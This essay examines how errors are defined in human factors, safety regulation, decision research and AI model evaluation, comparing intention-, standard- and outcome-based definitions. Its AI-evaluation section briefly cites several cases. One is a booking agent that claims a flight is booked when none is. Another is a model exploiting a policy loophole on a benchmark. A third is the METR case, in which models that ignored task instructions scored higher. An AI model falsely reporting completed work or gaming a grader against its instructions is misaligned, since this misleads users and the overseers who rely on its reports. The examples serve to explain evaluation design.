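# Defining a model error in AI evaluation: intention, outcome and standard

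## What a claim of error says

An error is an action, decision or answer that departs from what it should have been. In AI evaluation, the testing of AI models on set tasks, evaluators count a model's errors to compare it with other models, judge whether it is ready for use and find what needs repair. Efforts to define error began before AI, mainly in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, and in safety research, where human error became a topic of its own late in the twentieth century after disasters such as the Tenerife aircraft collision, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Researchers in these fields have compared what people did with what they meant to do, with the outcome someone wanted, or with a rule or specification.

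Researchers who study human error have never agreed on one definition. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, observes that most people accept that an error is a deviation of some kind, and his examples range from a stumble, which deviates from the upright, to a sin. The disagreement is over what the deviation is from, and it affects estimates of how much human error contributes to incidents. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, a report for Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, cites a review of incident surveys from 1960 to 1990 in which these estimates ranged from about 20% to around 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences between industries, and some from surveys that counted errors of design, maintenance or management as well as those of operators. Massaiu holds that the estimates would still differ widely for a single industry and a single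 group of workers, because researchers mean different things by "human error". He does not measure that remaining difference, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from definitions alone.

### An event and a standard

Massaiu's own analysis begins with the point that no action is an error in itself. The same act can be exemplary in one situation and a gross mistake in another. Calling it an error is a judgement about how things ought to have gone, which observing the event alone cannot settle. To make that judgement, an evaluator describes the event, including the conditions in which it happened, and compares it with some standard of correctness.

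He illustrates this with a plant operator who opens the wrong valve and a driver who passes a red light, and breaks each story into separate statements.

| Kind of statement | Plant operator | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Opens valve X at time t | Crosses the junction at 11:32:12 pm |
| Conditions | Valve X is open at a later time, t1 | The light is red from 11:31:30 to 11:32:30 |
| Consequences | Polluting substances escape into the air | The risk at the junction rises |
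| Standard of correctness | Valve X is closed from t to t1 | Drivers stop at a red light |
| Error judgement | The operator wrongly opened valve X | The driver wrongly passed the light |
| Causes | The operator meant to open valve Y; the two switches are close together; the room is dim; the system gives no feedback | Perceptual confusion; people perform less well at night; a shower cut visibility; the left-turn light was green |
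| Responsibility | The workplace and working conditions are "error forcing" | The driver pays a fine |

The action, the conditions and the consequences are facts that a camera over the control panel and a gas sensor outside could record. The word "wrongly" adds a comparison between those facts and the requirement that the valve be closed from t to t1. If the plant's procedure had called for venting gas during those minutes, the operator would have acted correctly, even though the recordings would be identical.

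The consequences do not have to be serious. The driver hit nobody, but the risk at the junction rose. Massaiu even allows for consequences that are only hypothetical, but he does require a causal connection. The evaluator has to assume that the action led to its consequences, or that the surrounding conditions led to the action, and that the two did not merely coincide.

Identifying an error is separate from explaining its cause. The operator reached for valve Y and got valve X, which explains what happened and makes the event a slip, an action that did not go as its actor intended. Whatever the explanation, valve X was open when it should have been closed. The causes an investigator lists depend on the investigator's theory of human behaviour, so two people can agree that an error occurred and disagree about why.

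Responsibility is also a separate question from error. In both stories, outside circumstances made the failure more likely, but the blame falls on the design of the workplace in one and on the driver in the other. The judgement that an error occurred does not explain this difference.

People usually don't notice the standard because they share it. They agree without discussion that an action came too late or was performed on the wrong object. Disagreements arise when the procedure is vague or the written rule differs from normal practice. Even the common distinction between omissions (leaving something out) and commissions (doing something wrong) depends on an agreed standard. Without one, as Massaiu points out, every commission is also an omission. An operator who opened valve X also failed to open valve Y, so someone counting carelessly would record two errors for one action.

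He therefore defines human error in general as a failure to reach an intended goal, "the divergence of a fact from a standard". The goal may be the person's own, or one that other people or an organisation have set for that person. He adds that this would define error of any kind if it did not refer to goals, which are cognitive and intentional and so make the errors human. Without the reference to goals, the definition fits anything that someone can hold to a standard, including a language model.

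### Three families of definition

A much-quoted definition from John Senders and Neville Moray's *Human Error* (1991) gives the main candidates for the standard. It defines an error as something a person has done that meets at least one of three descriptions: it was "not intended by the actor", it was "not desired by a set of rules or an external observer", or it "led the task or system outside its acceptable limits".

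Each clause corresponds to a family of definitions. In an intention-based definition, an error is an act that did not go as its actor intended, or a plan that did not achieve the actor's goal. In a standard-based definition, it is a departure from a rule, procedure, specification or reference answer. In an outcome-based definition, it is an act that led to an undesired result or took a system outside acceptable limits.

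The operator in the valve example errs in all three senses, but these errors can occur separately. If a second valve further down the pipe had held the gas back, the operator would still have slipped and breached the procedure, but no gas would have been released. If the procedure had been faulty and the operator had followed it exactly, the gas would have escaped without a slip or a breach.

Safety bodies differ on whether intention or outcome defines an error. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a human error as an action or decision that was not intended, and classes deliberate departures from a rule separately as violations. American air traffic control records an "operational error" when the required separation between aircraft is lost, according to *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. A controller who misspeaks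 but corrects the instruction before the aircraft draw close has therefore made an error under the British definition, but not an operational error under the American one. If a controller knowingly lets two aircraft come too close, that is a violation under the British definition and an operational error under the American one.

The families overlap, though. Senders and Moray put rules and the wishes of an observer into the same clause, but an observer may wish that the operator follow the procedure or that the plant not leak, and the second wish concerns an outcome. Acceptable limits are mixed too, since somebody has to set them. The minimum separation between two aircraft, for example, is a rule about a physical distance.

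In *Human Error*, Hansen (2006) tried to clarify the term "human error" through concept analysis, a method that examines how a literature uses a word, identifies its defining attributes and tests them on model, borderline and contrary cases. He reviewed writing from several industries and professions. He argued that most people understand the term intuitively, but that it would be premature to assume they all understand the same thing by it, and that researchers rarely agree on how to define or prevent error.

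Hansen's definition, which Majić quotes in *Understanding Human Error in Aviation*, illustrates the disagreement. Hansen defines an error as a "voluntary and deliberate action" by which a person interacting with a system exceeds the tolerances that the system defines. This probably conflicts less than it appears to with the British regulator's definition, which requires an unintended act, because "deliberate" can describe the act of turning a switch without implying that the person meant to exceed the tolerances. Even on that reading, Hansen judges error by the system's tolerances, while the regulator judges it by the person's intention.

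### Different standards for different purposes

Much of this disagreement arises because people use the word "error" for different purposes. In *'Human Error' and 'Honest Mistakes'*, a 2023 article for an air traffic safety magazine, Shorrock sorts the standards by profession. Psychologists prefer to measure deviation from a person's intentions, expectations or preferred outcomes. Safety and design specialists may use norms and rules, such as those in procedures or design documents. Courts use the law, which a person can break knowingly or unknowingly. The standard can belong to the person who acted, another person or group, an organisation or society, and people sometimes apply it only in hindsight. Shorrock briefly defines error as someone doing something they were not supposed to do, or failing to do something they were supposed to do, "according to someone".

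Massaiu attributes the differences between professions to the questions they are trying to answer. Engineers who estimate how often a plant will fail want to know whether an event caused the unwanted consequences. When an operator fails to start a back-up water supply, the engineers break the failure down into elementary functions for which they have failure rates, such as reading a meter or diagnosing a fault within ten minutes. They define an error as a function that the operator did not perform, regardless of the operator's own view. Psychologists want to know what produced the action, and are interested even in harmless slips. Lawyers want to know how much choice the person had.

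For this reason he treats working definitions as more or less adequate to a purpose, rather than as true or false. Once an investigator has stated the purpose and the standard, whether the valve was open when it should have been closed is still a question of fact. Leaving the standard unstated is dangerous. According to a Flight Safety Foundation review, a book on human error warns that one person can slip from one sense of "error" to another without noticing. For example, an analyst might count errors by outcome and then explain them as lapses of attention.

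### How a model evaluation works

A model evaluation is a test procedure that compares the event with the standard. Guides to the procedure include *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The evaluator starts with a task, which has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at the task is a run, which both guides call a "trial". The model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits. The run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, and an outcome, the state of the test environment at the end. The two can conflict. For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader, which may be a program,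 another model or a person, then marks the run as right or wrong. The grader may compare the result with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, run tests on the model's code, or apply a rubric, a written list of what a response must contain to reach each level. The score summarises the marks, most simply as the share that are right.

In Massaiu's terms, the transcript and the outcome describe the event, the reference answer or rubric is the standard of correctness, and the grader's mark is the error judgement. The score does not identify cause or responsibility. Learning why a run failed requires reading the transcript, which NAAIMES advises evaluators to do because a low score can hide misread instructions, formatting errors or quiet refusals.

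A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each task several times, and the model's score then depends on what they count as failing the task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the agent will pass all three out of three about 42% of the time and at least one out of three about 98% of the time. Requiring three successes suits a customer-service agent that has to work for every customer, while requiring one suits a tool that proposes several solutions to a programmer who needs only one that works.

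Which kind of wrong answer matters most also depends on the model's purpose. NAAIMES gives the example of a firm using a model to screen job applicants. If the firm is afraid of missing strong candidates, wrongful rejections are the more serious error. If it wants to filter out unqualified ones, wrongful acceptances are more serious. The same decisions can look good when judged by one kind of error and poor when judged by the other.

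### Which runs count, and what gets fixed

The same model behaviour can be a failure under one standard and a success under another. Anthropic reports a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, handled a flight booking in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model found a loophole in the policy and, in the company's view, reached a better solution for the user. The run failed by the evaluation's written standard but succeeded when judged by the outcome the user wanted. This is a single anecdote from the model's own developer.

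The effect on a whole score can be large. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the company fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The 53-point rise reflects both changes, so it does not measure the effect of the grading faults alone. Still, a developer who took the 42% at face value would have looked for weaknesses in the model, even though much of what needed fixing was in the test.

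The wrong repair can also do harm. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, discovered that the instructions for several of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only runs that exceeded it. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instructions lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. The grader was therefore counting runs as errors when they were correct by the written instructions. The remedy was to correct the tasks. Training a model on those marks would have rewarded it for disregarding its instructions.

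## Error as an act that did not go as intended

The best-known intention-based definitions of error come from two psychologists, Donald Norman and James Reason, who both studied trivial blunders. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the incident that drew Reason to the subject. In the early 1970s he was about to spoon tea leaves into a pot when his cat began howling for food. He opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot. Under an intention-based definition this was an error because he had meant to put tea in the pot, even though he broke no rule and did little harm.

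### Slips

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and used them to outline how an intention turns into movement. In his theory, skilled action depends on schemas, organised units of memory that can direct a sequence of movements. The highest-level schema, the parent, is the intention. It activates child schemas for the parts of the action, and each of these starts to run when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. A skilled person therefore only has to intend the whole action, and the parts mostly run automatically.

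Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along the road he usually takes home. Because the two routes are nearly the same, he remembers the way to the store as a deviation from the way home. If the schema for the turn is not active enough when he reaches the turn, he continues out of habit and arrives home without any fish, even though he intended the right thing and drove well.

He sorts slips by where this process fails. Someone may specify the intended act too loosely and throw a dirty shirt into the toilet because the toilet is shaped like the laundry basket. A schema may lose its activation, which leaves a person staring into the refrigerator with no idea why. Or a schema may run at the wrong moment, as when a jogger who had been counting steps answered a woman's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three".

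To notice a slip, people have to compare what they did with what they meant to do, and they may not do so until later. One person poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and discovered the slip only when she wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. Norman points out that if someone forgets both the action and the intention, little will alert either that person or an onlooker. A count that relies on people noticing slips will therefore probably miss many omissions.

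Norman takes intentions as given and sets aside bad goals, bad decisions and faulty problem-solving, which people also call errors. One category he does include, the mode error, does not clearly fit the definition of a slip as an act that did not go as intended. A mode error occurs when someone misjudges the state of a machine. In one experimental text editor, typing the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands would destroy the entire manuscript, along with the means of undoing the damage. A user who did this pressed the intended keys. Whether the act was a slip depends on whether "intention" covers only the keystrokes or also the user's aim of adding a word to the manuscript.

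### Reason's wider definition

Reason's 1990 definition covers bad plans as well as bad execution. As Massaiu quotes it, an error is any occasion on which "a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome", unless chance caused the failure.

Reason uses two examples, which Darby quotes, to explain why he excludes chance. In one, falling space debris hits a pedestrian crossing the street. The pedestrian doesn't reach the other side but has made no error, because the debris was outside his control. In the other, a golfer slices a ball that bounces off a tree and onto the green. Reason says this could "hardly be called correct performance". But his definition does not quite support that verdict, because it requires a failure to reach the intended outcome and the ball is on the green. To count the stroke as an error, an evaluator would have to compare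 it with the one the golfer planned.

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists the questions Reason uses to classify a failure. He first asks whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the movement was involuntary, and he does not count it as an error. If so, he asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the person made a slip or had a lapse (a failure of memory). If they did, he asks whether they achieved the desired outcome. If they didn't, the person probably made a mistake, meaning the plan was inadequate.

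He divides mistakes into two kinds, using a framework from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. A rule-based mistake happens when people think they recognise the problem and have a ready-made solution for it. They may apply a good rule where it doesn't fit, apply a bad rule, or fail to apply a good one. A family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses meningitis has misapplied a rule that is usually right. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a new situation, when people have no rule to apply and must work out a solution.

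Reason's examples from medicine show all four kinds of error:

- A physician prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. This is a slip.
- A nurse gives a dose late. This is a lapse.
- A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust the dose of an aminoglycoside, a type of antibiotic, for a patient with kidney problems. This is a rule-based mistake.
- A junior doctor fails to adjust the dose for such a patient because he or she does not know that kidney disease requires it. This is a knowledge-based mistake.

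The labels depend on facts about the people that may not appear in the patient's records. The nurse's late dose was a lapse only if she forgot it. If she misread the schedule, or decided to see a sicker patient first, the dose would be just as late but the label would change. The physician with the wrong formula and the junior doctor could order the same excessive dose for different reasons.

A further question is whether the person knowingly broke a rule, which separates violations from errors. According to Darby, Reason took up violations because of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A slip at the start of a test left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise the power to the level they wanted but deliberately carried on, in serious violation of safe operating procedures, partly because they were determined to finish the test and partly because they did not really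 understand the physics of the reactor. Since this misunderstanding contributed to the violation, a person who knowingly breaks a rule may also be making a mistake. Reason accepts this overlap and writes that failing to comply with a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

### The case for judging by intention

Judging by intention helps an investigator separate bad luck from bad planning. There may be nothing to correct when a sound plan fails by chance, but if a bad plan succeeds by chance, someone will probably use it again and fail. An investigator who judged only by the result would tend to correct the sound plan and keep the bad one.

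Knowing the type of error also helps an investigator choose a remedy. Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error have different mechanisms, occur in different parts of an organisation and require different methods of risk management. In his medical examples, the physician who wrote 5 instead of 0.5 already knew the right dose, so more teaching would do little good, but a prescribing system that flags unusual doses might help. The junior doctor needs teaching, and the physician with the wrong formula needs to be given the right one.

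Violations need a different remedy. Darby reports that Reason doubts the value of "get tough" policies, because supervisors don't catch most offenders and some workers believe they can't meet their targets without breaking the rules. Reason would rather make compliance more attractive, with workable procedures that describe the quickest and most efficient way to do the job.

Classifying errors by visible behaviour gives less guidance. Norman objects that categories such as omission and substitution do not reveal the mechanism, and Reason's account of omissions supports him. A step can be omitted because the plan never included it, the person forgot the intention, the step dropped out during execution, or a check on progress failed to catch its absence. An investigator who records only "step omitted" cannot tell which of these to fix.

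Severe consequences can also mislead people about the kind of error that caused them. Reason says that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a fatal act must have been a monumental blunder, when it may have been a commonplace slip. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales tried to drive a double-decker under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. He normally drove the route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion, in which a person follows a familiar routine instead of the intended one, as Norman did on his drive to the fish store. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are of this kind.

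The categories don't always fit real errors neatly. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a 2019 study, sorted errors into Reason's types and found that some fitted more than one. It also added a category for communication errors. The categories are still useful, since a single prescription can go wrong in several ways, but the totals for each type need not add up to the number of errors.

### What "intention" means

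Massaiu agrees that a psychologically sound definition of human error has to refer to intentions or reasons, but he objects that people confuse three meanings of "intention". An intention can be a goal, which is the outcome someone expects from an activity, or a plan, which includes the actions as well as the outcome. It can also be a conscious mental state. Massaiu connects this third sense with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that psychological acts are directed at some object and fully present to consciousness.

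Massaiu finds a confusion about the word "intention" in a short definition that Norman published in 1983. Norman describes a mistake as an inappropriate intention and a slip as an action that is "not what was intended". For slips, "intention" means the expected outcome, as when an operator intended to push one button and pushed another. For mistakes, Massaiu argues, it has to mean the plan rather than the person's overall goal, because an inappropriate overall goal would make the act a violation, such as sabotage.

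Massaiu therefore describes a mistake as an inconsistent plan and defines inconsistency in symbols. P is the plan, E its execution, SG a sub-goal and OG the overall goal. In the table, ⇒ means "implies" and ⇏ means "does not imply". A plan is inconsistent if it meets either condition in its row.

| Task | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | P ⇏ E | P ⇒ E, but E ⇏ OG |
| Complex | P ⇏ E, or E ⇏ SG | P ⇒ E and E ⇒ SG, but SG ⇏ OG |

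In a simple task, a plan can fail by not leading to a specific action, or by leading to one that does not achieve the overall goal. A complex task has a sub-goal between the action and the overall goal, so the plan can also fail because the action does not achieve the sub-goal, or because the sub-goal does not serve the overall goal.

Reason's kidney-patient examples fit this scheme. Suppose the overall goal is to treat the infection without harming the patient. The physician who used the wrong formula has a suitable sub-goal, a dose that the patient's kidneys can handle, but the prescription does not provide it (E ⇏ SG). The junior doctor's sub-goal is the usual dose. The prescription provides it, but that dose is unsafe for this patient (SG ⇏ OG). By contrast, the physician who wrote 5 milligrams has a consistent plan but fails to carry it out.

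In this notation, choosing the wrong sub-goal is a mistake, because a sub-goal is a means to another goal, but choosing the wrong overall goal is a violation.

The notation leaves the meanings of E and the arrows unclear. The condition P ⇏ E makes sense only if it means that the plan fails to settle what to do. If E meant whatever the person actually did, every slip would satisfy the condition and count as a faulty plan. The arrows have to mean something like "would normally lead to" rather than "guarantees", because some accident could defeat almost any plan. This reading brings back Reason's exclusion of chance.

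### Whose intended outcome

Massaiu also objects that Reason's definition does not say who must intend the outcome. If only the actor's desired consequences count, he argues, then an investigator would typically have to rely on the actor's own experience of having made an error. But a definition can't depend on actors recognising their own mistakes. Reason himself says that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain debatable even after someone detects them.

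This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Massaiu himself points out, an outsider can infer a person's intentions from public evidence, the way cognitive psychologists do. An investigator could establish that the junior doctor wanted the patient to recover safely and judge the prescription against that goal, even if the doctor never noticed a problem.

A harder case is someone who achieves everything they intended but doesn't do what others required. Suppose nobody has told a new nurse about a mandatory check. She completes her round as planned without the check, her patients come to no harm, and she has not knowingly broken a rule. Someone applying Reason's questions would find no error, but the hospital would record one. Whether it should depends on whether the hospital's intentions count as well as the nurse's.

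Violations raise the same problem. Massaiu borrows J. Leplat's distinction between the task as prescribed and the task as the worker redefines it. From the worker's point of view, a violation requires a deliberate choice to depart from the prescribed task, but an outsider may also count departures by people who never knew the rule and "routine violations" so habitual that nobody deliberates about them. A worker may also knowingly break a written rule to serve the system's larger objectives, such as safety. Massaiu concludes that the line between errors and violations is far from clear.

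### Versions from medicine and aviation

The US Institute of Medicine adapted Reason's definition in *To Err Is Human*, its report on patient safety. It defines an error as either failing to complete a planned action as intended or using the wrong plan to achieve an aim. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, which compares definitions with physicians' own views, identifies this as the most common definition in the medical literature. The definition addresses part of Massaiu's complaint, because "intended" now applies only to execution, and the quality of the plan is considered separately. As *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* explains, an error in this sense may or may not harm the patient.

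The change in wording affects cases that involve luck. A wrong plan is now an error even if it happens to work, and so is the golfer's slice, because he did not complete the stroke as intended. But the Institute's wording does not mention chance, so read literally, it also counts the pedestrian's failure to cross the street as an error. It also does not specify whose aim counts or who decides that a plan was wrong.

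Some later writers think that the Institute broadened Reason's concept. *What do family physicians consider an error?* claims that he originally used "error" only for failed execution and called a wrong plan a "mistake". *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management*, a 2023 paper, also separates errors from mistakes in its account of his work. But his 1990 definition includes wrong plans, because a person can carry out a bad plan faithfully and still fail to achieve the intended outcome. The table of definitions in *What do family physicians consider an error?* also attributes to him a definition that covers both cases, "The failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". An error count based on the narrow reading would leave out the junior doctor's prescription.

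The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes the organization's intentions as well as the individual's in its definition of error. The 2018 edition of its *Safety Management Manual* defines an error as anything that operational staff do, or fail to do, that causes a departure from "organizational or the operational person's intentions or expectations". The wording is older than that edition, since the glossary entry *error* from Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, gives a 2006 ICAO document on training as its source.

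If a hospital adopted ICAO's definition, the new nurse's missed check would be an error, because the hospital expected her to do the check. An investigator could judge this without knowing what she intended, which would also be convenient when evaluating an AI model, whose intentions are in doubt. However, the definition is too broad to separate errors from violations, because a pilot who knowingly ignores a company procedure also deviates from the organisation's expectations. The word "expectations" broadens the definition further, because expectations, like the observer's wishes in Senders and Moray's definition, can concern an outcome as well as a rule.

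Australia's aviation regulator gave more weight to outcomes in its 2009 definition of error, which the Brazilian glossary also records. The definition kept the reference to the intentions or expectations of the crew or organisation, but added actions that reduce safety margins or make adverse events more likely.

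## Error as an undesired outcome

In 1993 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel defined error by its results. He used the term "erroneous action" for an action that "fails to produce the expected result and which therefore leads to an unwanted consequence".

The plant operator who opened valve X instead of valve Y meets both conditions, because valve Y stayed shut and gas escaped. If nothing unwanted had followed, opening valve X would not have been an erroneous action. Hollnagel's definition does not specify whose expectation counts and, unlike Reason's, does not exclude failures caused by chance.

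Senders and Moray's clause about acceptable limits is easier to satisfy, since an act only has to take the task or system past a limit. Two aircraft that pass too close have crossed one even if both land safely. (A limit on the action itself, such as a maximum dose, works more like a rule.)

### Grades of outcome

Most errors have no consequences, and often nobody notices them. Reason at first preferred to classify errors by intention, but he accepts that dangerous industries usually have to sort them by severity as well. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* uses four grades of severity and compares the last three by how often they occur and how much they reveal about causes.

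| Grade | Meaning | Frequency | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lesson | An unsafe act that did no harm but could have done in other circumstances | Not rated | Not rated |
| Exceedance | Performance that strays towards the edge of safe limits | Very high | Low |
| Incident | A close call serious enough to report or investigate, perhaps with minor damage | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
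| Accident | An event with significant harm, such as injury, death or pollution | Low to very low | Often very high |

An exceedance may or may not be an error. Airlines search flight recordings by computer for exceedances such as heavy landings and approaches that were too fast, and railways record every train that passes a red signal. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* reports that in British studies a large proportion of the red-signal incidents happened at relatively few signals. Reason attributes this less to error-prone drivers than to signals that were badly placed or hard to see. The railway could learn this from its records without deciding whether any particular driver had made an error.

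Investigators also face a trade-off between the grades. Accidents produce long reports but are too rare to reveal a trend quickly, whereas exceedances are common but their records contain little about the cause.

### The case for judging by outcome

An investigator can observe an outcome without knowing what anyone was thinking. For example, a patient's chart can show when a nurse gave a late dose and what happened to the patient, but not whether the nurse had forgotten it.

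People who make errors may not know why they made them. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes a case from the Second World War. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Force, studied the Boeing B-17 bomber, which crash-landed unusually often. He found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, and that pilots busy with landing were retracting the wheels instead of the flaps. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other. According to the review, these errors then virtually disappeared, and the people who made such errors were often as perplexed as the psychologists about why.

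Chapanis knew from the crashes which aircraft to examine, but he had to study the cockpit to find the cause. The crashes were also what the air force most wanted to prevent. A definition of error that ignored them could have grouped the pilots' slips with Reason's example of cat food in the teapot, since in both cases someone absent-mindedly substituted one familiar object for another.

Judging by outcome still depends on whether somebody wants the result. Read and colleagues point out that systems just function, and that people call the outcome a success or a failure depending on whether it meets their purposes. A gas sensor can detect a leak, but the leak is undesired only because people want clean air. Nobody will dispute that a leak is undesired, but people might disagree about whether a refund is, if a customer-service model grants one that the customer wanted and the shop did not.

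### Incidents and hazards involving AI

Governments have used outcomes to decide which events involving AI to record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before proposing definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can affect people's health, property, communities or the environment, or disrupt critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Violations of human rights and of certain legal protections also count.

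An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. Near misses are therefore hazards, as are Reason's free lessons when an AI system is involved. Judging by outcome has less of an advantage here, because a near miss has no harm to record and an investigator has to estimate what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

The European Union's AI Act covers a narrower set of events. Under its definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidelines, an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction or involvement has caused one of several harms, even indirectly. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists them:

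- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Once the relevant rules apply, providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities. The European Commission says the duty is meant to help detect risks early, ensure accountability, allow quick action and build public trust. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised.

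Both texts define harmful events rather than errors. Perset and Aranda include harm from deliberate misuse, so someone who uses a model to spread lies about a neighbour may cause an AI incident even though the model did what that person asked. They also include harm that occurs before a system is in use, such as a developer infringing copyright by training on protected works. But a model that gets half its sums wrong in a laboratory test has caused no incident if nobody relies on the answers. An evaluator who used incident reports to count model errors would therefore include events that involved no model error and miss most of the errors the model made.

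The lists cover departures from rules as well as outcomes. Breaking a law that protects fundamental rights is one such departure, whether or not anyone can identify an injury.

### The same act with different results

The main objection to outcome-based definitions is that the result depends on circumstances as well as the act. James Reason compares someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster with the operator at Chernobyl who moved a control wrongly. The first slip causes mild embarrassment. The second was a necessary part of the chain of events that destroyed the reactor, but could not have destroyed it alone. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong folder. Nothing is lost if the folder is empty, but a company may lose years of records if the folder holds the only copy of its accounts. The agent issued the same command on the same evidence in both cases, and a developer would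 want to correct that behavior in both.

Decision analysts make a related distinction between a good decision and a good outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They ran five experiments to test whether people judge decisions that way. Most of the experiments gave participants everything the decision maker had known, including the odds, so the outcome added nothing relevant.

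In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One was a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of comparisons, but each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the difference smaller.

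The students may have thought the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey asked another 40 people to rate choices between gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. One choice was between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people who read that a man took the gamble rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he declined it. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

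The last experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. Each of 111 students read about another student who drew cards for both of them, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck held fewer red cards, than after a red one. The student who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won. Among the 29 participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Among the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

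Most of these groups were small and consisted of students at one American university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people and a preregistered analysis in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person saw only one version. The decision to operate scored 1.78 when the patient lived and 0.68 when he died, a larger gap than in the original.

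The replication also casts some doubt on the idea that people are violating their own principles. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings, and seven said no. Most people in the replication said yes. Only 44 of 705 answered below the midpoint of the scale, and even they rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Many people may therefore be applying an outcome standard that they believe in. The standard still doesn't help someone decide whether to repeat a decision, since the next patient faces the same odds whatever happened to the last one.

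### Expert judges

Professional reviewers also judge the same care differently when the outcome changes. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one of the two versions. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

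In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. A hospital that counted substandard care from such reviews would get a very different total depending on how badly its patients were hurt.

The 2023 experiment in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* is closer to a grader's work. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the patient's outcome, varied. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25, close to a fail, when the patient did badly.

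Training in safety may weaken the effect without removing it. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents with investigation findings, and varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a five-point scale, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for a death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change. The recommended remedies also changed with the outcome. Among the 41 experts in patient safety, six chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm and ten did when the patient died. With so few experts, these figures are only a rough guide to how much training helps.

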